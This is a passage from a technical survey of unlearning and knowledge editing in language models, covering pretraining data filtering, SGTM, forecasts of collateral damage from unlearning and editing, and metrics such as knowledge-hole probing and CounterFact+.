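*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Another language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training documents. A gentler version, used only in the final stage of training, passed flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than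 once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

Filtering reduced the models' accuracy on questions about dangerous biology to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The removal also lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text.

The effect on nearby subjects is less clear. The team divided MMLU into 53 subjects outside biology and a benign biology set of high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both sets because these overlap too much with WMDP. That is reasonable if the aim is to test clearly harmless knowledge, but it excludes the subject in which RMU did the most damage to Zephyr. They also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

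Much of what such a filter removes is probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites 98% recall and 44% precision for the *Deep Ignorance* filter. The filter caught nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Raising precision would keep more ordinary biology but might let more hazardous documents through.

Filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt. The team consider this a weakness in models with public weights but useful in models that a company hosts, because the company could keep specialist texts in a database that only trusted users can access. This arrangement is closer to the brain's two stores than the editing methods are, because the sensitive knowledge is only in the separate store.

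### Giving hazardous knowledge its own weights

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to vary overlap, but Shilov and colleagues designed it to remove knowledge. After training, the developer sets the weights reserved for a subject to zero. Shilov and colleagues tested this on biology, using a model trained on Wikipedia that was the same size as Wybitul and colleagues' models. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

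At any given loss on general subjects, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general loss, though the researchers give 6% elsewhere in the paper.

On the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, the final models ranked as follows, from the lowest loss to the highest:

1. The model trained on everything
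2. The model trained with the weak filter
3. The SGTM model after deletion
4. The model trained with the strict filter

The weak filter did some damage even though it kept every article on the adjacent subjects, because the model missed what it could have learned about medicine from biology articles. No refinement of the unlearning step could avoid this loss. The weakly filtered model is also, in effect, a reference model retrained without the forget set. Measured against such a reference, it has no damage, although it learned less about medicine than the model trained on everything.

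SGTM did more harm to adjacent subjects than the weak filter, but it also removed more biology. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM has the better trade-off because, when they compared models saved at different points in training, it removed more biology at equal loss on adjacent subjects. A developer choosing between the finished models still has to give up some medical knowledge to remove the extra biology. The paper reports the harm only as differences in loss, so it is hard to say how it would affect answers to medical questions.

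The extra removal comes from biology in articles with other labels. To measure how much knowledge from unlabelled text remains after SGTM, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights, because those weights already handled Spanish. Leakage into the other weights was smaller in larger models, at least between 8 and 64 million weights.

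A developer can therefore label only the clearest cases and leave mixed articles in the training data, which keeps harmless text that a strict filter would discard. But the process that moves unlabelled Spanish into the reserved weights might also move harmless knowledge that resembles the target, and deleting those weights would then remove it. English and Spanish stories share few words, so that test is weak evidence about this risk. Losing harmless knowledge in this way could explain the higher loss on medicine, but so could the general slowdown in training, and the experiment does not separate the two.

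SGTM's deletion seems to remove knowledge more thoroughly than RMU does. With further training on a mixture of biology and other text, the RMU model returned to its original loss on biology within 50 steps. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, compared with 350 for the strictly filtered model and 325 for the weakly filtered one.

This evidence all comes from very small models. They were too weak for WMDP to give meaningful results, and biology was probably a much larger share of their training text than hazardous material is in practice. Developers must also decide what to separate before training, so the method can't be applied to models that already exist. Its advantage over filtering is that one training run produces both a full model for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. Users of the reduced model are still affected by any loss in medicine and chemistry.

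## Can the damage be predicted before the model is changed?

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from an existing model has to choose a forget set, a retain set and a method. Finding out what those choices damage takes a full unlearning run followed by tests. A good forecast would let the developer reject a risky forget set early, or keep training the model on the knowledge most likely to be damaged. Some researchers instead predict how hard each item will be to remove, as in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026), but removing an easy item may still damage related knowledge.

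Most studies judge a forecast by Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if ranking the items by predicted damage gives the same order as ranking them by observed damage, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Forecasts based on similarity have scored above 0.9 in some experiments on unlearning and editing, but below 0.1 in experiments on ordinary finetuning.

### Forecasts from the texts alone

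In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) first measured the damage from unlearning 100 forget sets so that they could build a forecast. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics with an embedding model and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They removed each set separately from two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own output.

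They measure damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a passage's perplexity doubles, the typical probability of the correct next token has halved. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods, but the size of the increase varied. Gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold for Qwen, whereas NPO and UNDIAL raised it by only 5 to 65% for either model. As in RippleBench, the choice of method affected the damage more than the choice of model.

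Su and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions written from the passages to test Llama after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% on the forget set, from 57.9% to 54.3% on the same topic and from 59.0% to 56.2% on other topics. The drop was therefore only slightly larger on the same topic (3.6 points) than on other topics (2.8 points), a much smaller difference than the perplexities suggest. Forecasting perplexity may therefore be of little help in predicting which questions a model will get wrong.

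The forecast predicts a damage ratio for a forget set $f$ and some other set of passages $e$:

$$\rho = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}.$$

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so $\rho$ is the rise in loss on the other passages divided by the rise on the forget set. A value of 0 means no damage, and a value of 1 means that loss rose as much on the other passages as on the forget set. Calculated from the average figures for Llama under gradient ascent, $\rho$ is about 0.81 for passages on the same topic and 0.54 for passages on other topics.

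Dividing by the strength of the forgetting makes gentle and aggressive runs comparable, but it also makes the ratio unstable when the model has forgotten very little. If the forget set's perplexity rises by only 5%, a 1% error in the other set's perplexity moves $\rho$ by 0.2. This may be one reason NPO's damage was the hardest to predict.

For each pair of sets, Su and colleagues calculated 80 features. Some describe one set, such as the length of its passages and how much they resemble one another. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their average embeddings (centroids). They then trained three standard regression models to predict $\rho$ from these features. All the features come from the texts and a separate embedding model, so none of them measures the language model's own representations. Good predictions would show that damage correlates with the similarity of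 the texts, but not that overlap inside the model causes it.

Each new forecast takes little compute because it needs only embeddings, but training the regression required the results of 90 unlearning runs for every combination of model and method. A developer who changed the method would have to repeat those runs unless the existing regression also worked for the new method, and Su and colleagues don't report testing whether it would.

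They did test whether it carries over to new topics. Using nine of the topics, they trained on forget sets from eight and tested on the ninth, leaving out each topic in turn. They kept the tenth topic for a final test. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the forecast explains:

| Model | Unlearning method | Nine topics, best regression | Tenth topic, same regression | Tenth topic, best regression |
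|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

A developer has to pick a regression method before seeing the results for a new topic, so the fourth column is more realistic than the fifth. In that column, the forecasts explained about half of the variation for gradient ascent and NPO, and over 80% for UNDIAL. These results are useful, but they come from a single held-out topic, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary across new topics.

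The published rank correlations are harder to interpret. One figure gives up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models. A table gives only 0.541 and 0.591 for the same two methods on Llama, although Su and colleagues describe the test in the same way. The $R^2$ values fit the figure better, because an $R^2$ of 0.82 implies an ordinary correlation of about 0.9. For the table, Su and colleagues may have ranked passages separately within each forget set, which would exclude the easily predicted differences between forget sets, but they do not explain the gap. Until they do, 0.93 is not a safe estimate of how well the forecast ranks damage.

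The same table includes a forecast that uses only the centroids. It scored 0.426 for gradient ascent (the full forecast scored 0.541), 0.353 for NPO (0.557) and 0.597 for UNDIAL (0.591). The distance between the two sets' averages therefore accounts for most of the full forecast's performance on gradient ascent and all of it on UNDIAL.

All the pairs come from only ten topics, which Su and colleagues chose to be well separated. Pairing 100 forget sets with 100 evaluation sets gives 10,000 results, but they are far from independent, so the very small p-values for individual features mean little. The split by topic applies to the forget sets, so the training data may have included the same evaluation passages paired with other forget sets. The regression may therefore have learned which passages tend to be damaged regardless of the forget set.

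Predicting the damage from removing hazardous knowledge is harder than this test in two ways. A developer removing dangerous virology needs to know what will happen to other virology knowledge, which an embedding model places very close to the target. Su and colleagues also did not test RMU, which changes representations directly, and they warn that the same features may not predict its damage.

### Forecasts from gradients

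GradSim, from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looks inside the model. For two facts $x$ and $y$, with questions $q$ and answers $a$, it is the cosine between two gradients:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right).$$

GradSim is close to the inner product in the first-order rule for the effect of a training step, but with the lengths of the gradients divided out. Qin and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, and found that the Pearson correlation between GradSim and the effect on related facts reached 0.85.

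That result covers only changes the editor wanted. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for instance, the model should now say that he speaks Arabic, and GradSim predicted how well such consequences followed. For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability, which is a negative result for forecasting collateral damage. They take it as a sign that GradSim is specific to wanted changes.

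Two of the failure cases are more encouraging. After the DiCaprio edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. When asked about his language, the models tended to answer "Syria", and gradient similarity was higher for that wrong answer than for "Arabic". Gradient similarity may therefore show where a new answer will spread, whether or not it is correct there.

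### Forecasts from activations

CLaRE replaces the gradients with activations. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, take each fact's representation $h$ at the last token of the subject's name. They use the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for facts, usually about a third of the way through the model. The score for two facts is

$$\text{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos(h_i, h_j).$$

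CLaRE needs one partial run of the model per fact and no gradients. For Llama3-8B, each gradient takes up 32 gigabytes, while each CLaRE vector takes up 16 kilobytes. Storing Baser and colleagues' collection of 11,427 facts would take about 370 terabytes as gradients and 190 megabytes as CLaRE vectors. Comparing one pair of facts took 0.3 seconds with CLaRE and 0.9 seconds with GradSim.

They tested both scores on 1,000 pairs per model, each made up of an edited fact and a control fact that should not change. They measured the disturbance to the control fact in two ways: the size of the change in its answer's log-probability, and the length of the change in the whole vector of logits. These are the ranges of rank correlations across five editing methods:

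| Model | CLaRE, answer probability | GradSim, answer probability | CLaRE, all logits | GradSim, all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |

GradSim predicted the damage moderately well here, although Qin and colleagues found no such relationship for facts that should not change. One possible reason is that Qin and colleagues used the signed change in log-probability, so gains and losses could cancel, while Baser and colleagues used its absolute size. The two teams also used different facts.

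The correlations in the table are probably too high for ordinary use, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs by their outcome. They ran trial edits with AlphaEdit and selected pairs that covered a broad range of logit shifts. A sample stretched in this way makes any real relationship look stronger. Let $r$ be the correlation among unselected pairs, and let the damage vary $u$ times as much among the selected ones, as measured by the standard deviation. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation in the selected sample is

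$$R = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $u = 3$, it is 0.69. This example only illustrates the effect, since Baser and colleagues do not report $u$, but their description of the data suggests that the effect matters. They saw little disturbance below a CLaRE score of about 0.7 and a steep rise above it. Most pairs in the full collection score between 0.2 and 0.6, so most randomly chosen pairs would have little disturbance to predict. CLaRE's advantage over GradSim is more trustworthy than the size of either correlation, because both scores were tested on the same pairs.

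The paper's results for Llama3 also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The main results give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 for the logit shift, but a comparison of layers gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what should be the same pairs and the same layer.

A high CLaRE score also does not always mean that an edit will have a large side effect. After an edit that moved the capital of Denmark to London, GPT2-XL's log-probability for Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a CLaRE score of 0.88. For this reason, Baser and colleagues describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk. Another of their examples of a minimal effect is less convincing, because changing the language of the Italian Republic shifted the log-probability of the Dutch Republic's language by 2.12, about an eightfold rise or fall in probability.

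The choice of token also limits the score. A language model reads from left to right, so its representation of a name reflects only the words up to that point. In "The place of burial of Audrey Hepburn is", the representation can include the relation (place of burial). If the name comes first, every fact about Hepburn gets the same vector. CLaRE could then be used to predict which people's facts are at risk, but not to distinguish between facts about the same person.

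### Crowded neighbourhoods

GradSim and CLaRE compare two facts at a time. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also considers how the surrounding facts are arranged. For each edit to GPT-J, the researchers collected nearby facts that should stay the same and counted how many went from right to wrong. The rate averaged 65% across five editing methods and was highest for AlphaEdit, at 71%.

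These losses are much larger than those in AlphaEdit's own tests, where Llama3-8B lost about 22 points on neighbouring facts after 2,000 edits. This is probably because the neighbours here can include other facts about the edited subject, such as an athlete's nationality after an edit to their team. In ROME and similar editors, such facts have almost the same key as the edited one, so they are hard to protect.

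Before each edit, Huang and colleagues measured three properties. Key proximity is the average cosine between the edited fact's key and the keys of the facts to preserve. Gradient entanglement is the same average for gradients at the edited layer. Neighbourhood density is high when the preserved facts' keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ lie close to their own mean $\bar{k}$:

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert^2\right)^{-1}.$$

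For each property, they split the edits into three equal groups. Damage rose with key proximity and, most clearly, with density. Gradient entanglement was more weakly linked to damage, but it was associated with better spread of wanted changes. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that gradient similarity predicts wanted changes better than unwanted ones.

It is less clear why density should matter. In the algebra of a single edit, the share of the edit that leaks to another fact depends on how that fact's key relates to the edited key, so a tight cluster far from the edited key should be safe. Density may be a proxy for something else, such as a neighbourhood made up entirely of facts about the edited subject. Huang and colleagues present their results as correlations, and the results cover only one model. Their comparison of three groups of edits also doesn't show how well density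 would predict the damage from a new edit.

They did use the idea to build an editor, JNO, which makes smaller changes when the edited key is close to a key it should protect. On RippleEdits, JNO improved the scores for both wanted changes and preserved facts by at least 7%. But JNO also plans related edits together and rejects edits whose planned targets would not produce the right answers, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from predicting damage.

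### Forecasts from past forgetting

Similarity predicted the damage very poorly in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024). Jin and Ren finetuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B separately on each of 85 tasks, including translation, summarization and question answering. After each run, they measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents from the pretraining data.

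For OLMo-1B, this forgetting had almost no correlation with any of four measures of similarity between task and document. The rank correlations were −0.035 for shared vocabulary, 0.017 for representations, 0.052 for the inner product of the two gradients, and −0.009 for the inner product of the document's gradient with the actual change in the weights. The last result is the most surprising because, under the first-order rule, that inner product should approximate the rise in loss.

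The forgetting still followed a simple pattern. Let $z_{ij}$ be the rise in loss on document $j$ after training on task $i$. Jin and Ren approximate the whole table of results by a sum of products:

$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_{i1}\beta_{j1} + \alpha_{i2}\beta_{j2} + \dots + \alpha_{ir}\beta_{jr}.$$

With $r = 1$, each task has one number for how destructive it is, and each document has one for how fragile it is. Multiplying them gives the rise in loss, so a task at 2 and a document at 0.03 give a rise of 0.06. This version explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo experiments, so much the same documents were damaged whatever the model learned. With $r = 3$, the share was at least 69%. The additional terms capture more specific patterns, such as pages from the programming site Stack Overflow being damaged less when OLMo-7B learned summarization and more when it learned certain paraphrasing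 tasks.

These percentages measure how well the pattern fits results already in the table. To predict the effect of a new task, Jin and Ren first finetune the model on it and measure the damage to 30 randomly chosen documents. They then estimate the damage to the other documents from earlier tasks that had similar effects. This reduces testing, but the model must be finetuned before the prediction can be made. A version that needs less compute measures the 30 documents after a tenth of the training, and a developer could do the same by pausing an unlearning run early.

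The estimates are much better than chance. In one test, Jin and Ren predicted which questions OLMo-7B-Instruct would stop answering correctly. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if most flagged questions are forgotten and most forgotten questions are flagged. Their best method scored 58.2, against 6.4 for random guessing, but simply adding one number for the task and one for the question scored 55.8. On OLMo-7B's pretraining documents, the more elaborate method's typical error was less than 4% lower than the simple sum's. For another model, MPT-7B, it was 22% lower.

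Replaying the documents with the highest predicted damage reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones did. Choosing documents by the inner product of gradients worked no better than choosing them at random.

An earlier paper by Jin and Ren, on correcting single errors in a model, shows most directly why a forecast needs to know which items are fragile. Its baseline flags an item if past corrections have often made the model forget it, and ignores what the new correction is about. These are F1 scores for BART0, first on tasks like those used to train the forecast and then on new tasks:

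| Forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility only | 60.5 | 46.2 |
| Learned transfer of logit changes | 64.2 | 30.6 |
| Learned similarity of representations | 74.2 | 34.9 |
| Similarity of representations and fragility | 75.1 | 50.1 |

On familiar tasks, learned similarity did much better than fragility alone. On new tasks, both forecasts that left out fragility fell well below the baseline, and the combined forecast beat the baseline only slightly. These weak results would not have shown up in a test limited to familiar tasks.

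### Why the studies disagree

The forecasts differ in what they need and in the kind of change they predict:

| Forecast | What it needs | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreUnlearn | The texts and 90 past unlearning runs | Unlearning | Rank correlation of 0.51–0.93 in a figure, but 0.54–0.59 in a table |
| GradSim | One gradient per fact | Editing | 0.31–0.69 on selected pairs |
| CLaRE | One vector of activations per fact | Editing | 0.70–0.92 on selected pairs |
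| Similarity of text, representations or gradients | One vector or gradient per item | Ordinary finetuning | Below 0.1 |
| Past forgetting | Past runs and 30 measurements after training | Ordinary finetuning | F1 of 58, against 6 for guessing |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that learning and unlearning affect similar material differently. Finetuning on new material can improve or worsen a model's performance on similar old material. In the two-item linear model from earlier, the squared error on the old item is $s^2(1-s)^2$ after learning and $s^2$ after unlearning, where $s$ is the cosine between the items. If $s$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between $s$ and the damage is exactly zero for learning and 0.97 for unlearning. Similarity could therefore be useless for predicting damage in Jin and Ren's setting but very useful for gradient ascent, even if overlap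 drives the damage in both.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the inner product of a document's gradient with the change in the weights accounts for direction and still predicted nothing. The first-order rule holds only for small changes, and Jin and Ren trained for up to 1,000 steps, which may have changed the weights too much. They also compressed the gradients by random projection to save space. This adds noise, which could hide the signal if the true inner products are small.

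Another difference is that Su and colleagues predict the average damage to 50 passages, whereas Jin and Ren predict the damage to single documents. Averaging removes much of the noise. If similarity had a correlation of only 0.1 with the damage to one passage, its correlation with the average damage to 50 passages would be 0.58, assuming that all the passages in a set are equally similar to the target and that the rest of the variation is independent from passage to passage. A forecast might therefore identify the subject most at risk but not which questions in it the model will get wrong.

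The choice of pairs also matters, because similarity can predict damage only if it varies from pair to pair. Su and colleagues deliberately included pairs from the same topic and pairs from different ones, and Baser and colleagues covered a wider range of similarity. Jin and Ren compared tasks such as translation with a broad sample of pretraining text. Most of those pairs are probably about equally unrelated, so fragility would be the main difference between documents.

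Fragility could also explain part of the similarity scores' success. An answer that the model scores only slightly above the alternatives is easy to overturn, whatever the change. Neither Su and colleagues nor Baser and colleagues compare their forecasts with one based only on how often each item is damaged.

The relative importance of similarity and fragility may also depend on how long training runs. Dolgova and Stich analyse random labelling with no retain set and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Early in training, how far the model's output on an item differs from the retrained model's depends mainly on how much of the item lies in the forget directions. If training converges, every logit goes to zero on average, so each item loses the logit the retrained model would have given it, regardless of its overlap with the forget set.

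Jin and Ren's experiments are consistent with this. When they raised the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶ on OLMo-7B, the model forgot much more and the forgetting became simpler. In a comparison on 19 tasks, three terms explained 96% of the variation at the higher rate, up from 75%. Damage from aggressive unlearning may likewise depend more on how fragile each item is than on how close it is to the target.

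Unlearning may still cause more specific damage than ordinary finetuning, because the forget set comes from the same body of knowledge as its neighbours. Jin and Ren trained small networks on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, then finetuned them on new rotations. Fragility and destructiveness alone explained over 80% of the variation in damage when the new rotations lay outside the original range, but only about half when they lay within it. Within that range, which digits were damaged depended more on what the network learned.

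### What a fair test would need

The test should use topics that weren't used to develop the forecast, both for the forget sets and for the knowledge at risk, because a predictor that worked in one setting may fail in another. A 2025 study of simple networks found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far finetuning had moved a model's output on the training data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between this shift and forgetting for language models on one dataset, but often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six models, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it shows why a forecast should be tested on more than one dataset.

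The pairs should be a random sample of the knowledge a developer wants to keep, chosen without looking at the damage. This sample would contain few close neighbours of the target, so the test also needs a separate random sample of those. Across all of a model's knowledge, a high correlation between predicted and actual damage could come entirely from telling virology apart from history. A developer who removes dangerous virology already knows that history is less likely to be damaged than immunology, and needs to predict how damage will differ within biology.

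A simple baseline predicts damage from each item's fragility alone. The tester unlearns a range of other forget sets, records the loss on every item and uses each item's average loss as the prediction for the new forget set. Similarity should be judged by how much it improves on this baseline. Su and colleagues have already measured the effect of 100 forget sets on a shared collection of passages and released their data, so others could make this comparison for three unlearning methods without new training runs. Including RMU would require new runs, ideally at the same level of removal as the other methods.

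Finally, the score should reward identifying the most damaged items. Suppose a forecast ranks 950 of 1,000 items perfectly but scatters the 50 most damaged items at random through the list. Its rank correlation with the observed damage would still be about 0.90, yet its top 50 predictions would include only two or three of the 50 most damaged items. A better score is the share of the most damaged items that appear among the same number of top predictions. In this example it would be about 5%, no better than guessing.

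## Which locality metrics capture the damage?

Researchers have to measure collateral damage to check a forecast of it or to compare two unlearning methods, but different locality metrics can give conflicting results for the same model. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B lost only about a point on the general exam MMLU, but it produced incoherent text when Ko, Just and colleagues asked it how virology relates to medicine and other sciences (*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, 2025).

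A useful metric has to cover the knowledge most at risk, which for hazardous biology means harmless biology close to the forget set. It has to detect losses that are small or confined to a few facts. It should also distinguish harm from harmless change, because a model can word an answer differently without losing knowledge. It also needs a stated reference model and that model's score on the same test.

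Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, set similar requirements for metrics of forgetting. They want a metric that doesn't depend on a retrained model, because a developer who had one could use it instead of unlearning. They also want scores to reflect how much the model has forgotten and to stay stable when the developer later changes the model in unrelated ways. Measuring collateral damage is easier in one respect, because the developer always has the original model for comparison.

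### Averages over a broad benchmark

MMLU's test set contains 14,042 questions, of which 166 are about virology. If a model's virology score fell by 40 points, it would get about 66 more questions wrong, and its overall score would fall by

$$\frac{0.40 \times 166}{14{,}042} \approx 0.0047,$$

or just under half a point. Some evaluators average the scores of the 57 subjects instead, which gives virology more weight, but even then the fall is only 0.7 points. A score near 58% on this many questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a severe loss in virology is about as large as the sampling error. Comparing the two models question by question would be more sensitive, because most answers don't change, but papers usually print only the two totals.

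Zephyr's virology score fell by 26.5 points under RMU. That accounts for about 0.3 points of the one-point fall in its MMLU average.

Reporting MMLU's virology score separately keeps the overall average from hiding damage there, but the subject has only 166 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. MMLU also has no separate subject for immunology, which a developer removing dangerous virology knowledge would want to check. A broad benchmark can show that unlearning has not ruined the model as a whole, but it is a poor measure of damage to knowledge closely related to what was removed.

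### Questions written to find knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues wrote new questions for each unlearning task to find "knowledge holes", which are valid questions that the original model answers well and the altered model answers badly. A question doesn't count if the forget set contains the answer.

The first of their two methods, adjacent probing, starts from keywords in the forget set. A language model writes harmless questions around each keyword, so a text about mixing dangerous chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model then removes invalid questions and those that could be answered from the forget set.

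The second method, latent probing, searches for failures with reinforcement learning. A question-writing model proposes a question $q$, the altered model gives an answer $r$, and a judge model assigns a reward:

$$J(q, r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question,} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish,} \\ 0 \text{ to } 9 & \text{otherwise, with more for worse answers.} \end{cases}$$

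The question writer also earns a bonus for variety, so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful question. The researchers collected every question that earned a 10, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and questions that overlapped with the forget set.

They tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biology texts. They tested three other methods on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, using 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer. MT-Bench is a general test of written answers with the same scale:

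| Method | Adjacent, mean score | Adjacent, share scoring 1 | Latent, mean score | Latent, share scoring 1 | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 46% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 99% | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 39% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89% | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89% | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
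| NPO with retain training | 7.3 → 3.7 | 32% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82% | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 |

None of the original models' answers to adjacent questions scored 1. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.3 points under any method, so they captured almost none of the damage.

The adjacent results can serve as a damage rate because the researchers did not choose those questions by whether the altered model failed them. Under RMU, 48 of 105 answers scored 1 (95% confidence interval roughly 36 to 55%). But this rate applies only to the kind of question that remained after filtering. Filtering removed almost 90% of the 1,000 questions first written for RMU, probably because the forget set's research papers contain a lot of ordinary biology. Ko and colleagues treat the loss of that biology as intended, but many developers would not. The removed questions were presumably closer to the forget set than those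 kept, so the full damage to harmless related knowledge may be greater.

The latent results cannot serve as a damage rate. RMU's 98.7% means that the model failed 74 of 75 questions, but the researchers had kept those questions because the model had already failed them. In an experiment with LLMU, the search gave almost the same result for a nearly intact model and a badly damaged one. After 400 training steps, the model still gave harmful answers 54% of the time and its average on adjacent questions had barely moved, from 7.26 to 7.16, yet the search found questions on which it averaged 1.7. After 740 steps, its adjacent average was 3.4 and the search found questions on which it averaged 1.1.

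The search is more useful for showing how bad the failures can be and where they occur than for estimating typical damage. Such an estimate would require knowing how many questions the search tried and how often real users ask similar ones. Under the three methods tested on Mistral, the failures included answers to everyday questions about washing hands or losing weight. Under RMU, they were mostly answers to questions about viruses, vaccines and related research. Because gibberish earns the highest reward, the search may overlook fluent but wrong answers, which users are less likely to notice.

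The damage score in the LLMU experiment also depended heavily on the stopping point. Between steps 600 and 740, harmful answers fell from 4% to zero, and the adjacent average fell from 7.0 to 3.4. Scores also varied widely across three random seeds when Ko and colleagues trained all of the model's weights with LLMU, with an adjacent average of 5.2 and a standard deviation of about 2. The choice of judge mattered less, with averages from 5.2 to 5.8 across three judge models.

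Adding the failed questions to the retain set did not solve the problem. Over three further rounds of unlearning with LLMU, the adjacent average went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and each search found new failures. A fixed list of neighbours may therefore stop being a good test once developers train on it.

### Metrics for edited facts

Editing research defines more precisely what should stay the same. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model. For the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about other Seattle landmarks for which the edited model gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris".

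This score doesn't take any other answer into account. Suppose the original model gives Seattle a probability of 0.6, Portland 0.3 and Paris 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The edited model's most likely answer is now Portland, which is wrong, but the prompt still counts as a success because Seattle is more likely than Paris.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that CounterFact also misses side effects that appear when a prompt mentions the edited subject, because its neighbour prompts don't mention it. After they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model give Rome as Obama's birthplace. Their stricter version, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edit before each neighbour prompt.

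They also replaced the comparison of two answers with a divergence over the whole vocabulary. If $P(w)$ is the original model's probability for the next token $w$ and $P^*(w)$ is the edited model's, the neighbourhood divergence is

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

It is zero if nothing has changed and 0.21 in the example with Portland.

On GPT-J, the two benchmarks gave these neighbourhood scores in percent, with losses in points against the unedited model:

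| Model | CounterFact | Loss | CounterFact+ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | | 63 | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 4 | 54 | 9 |
| ROME | 79 | 4 | 33 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 1 | 40 | 23 |

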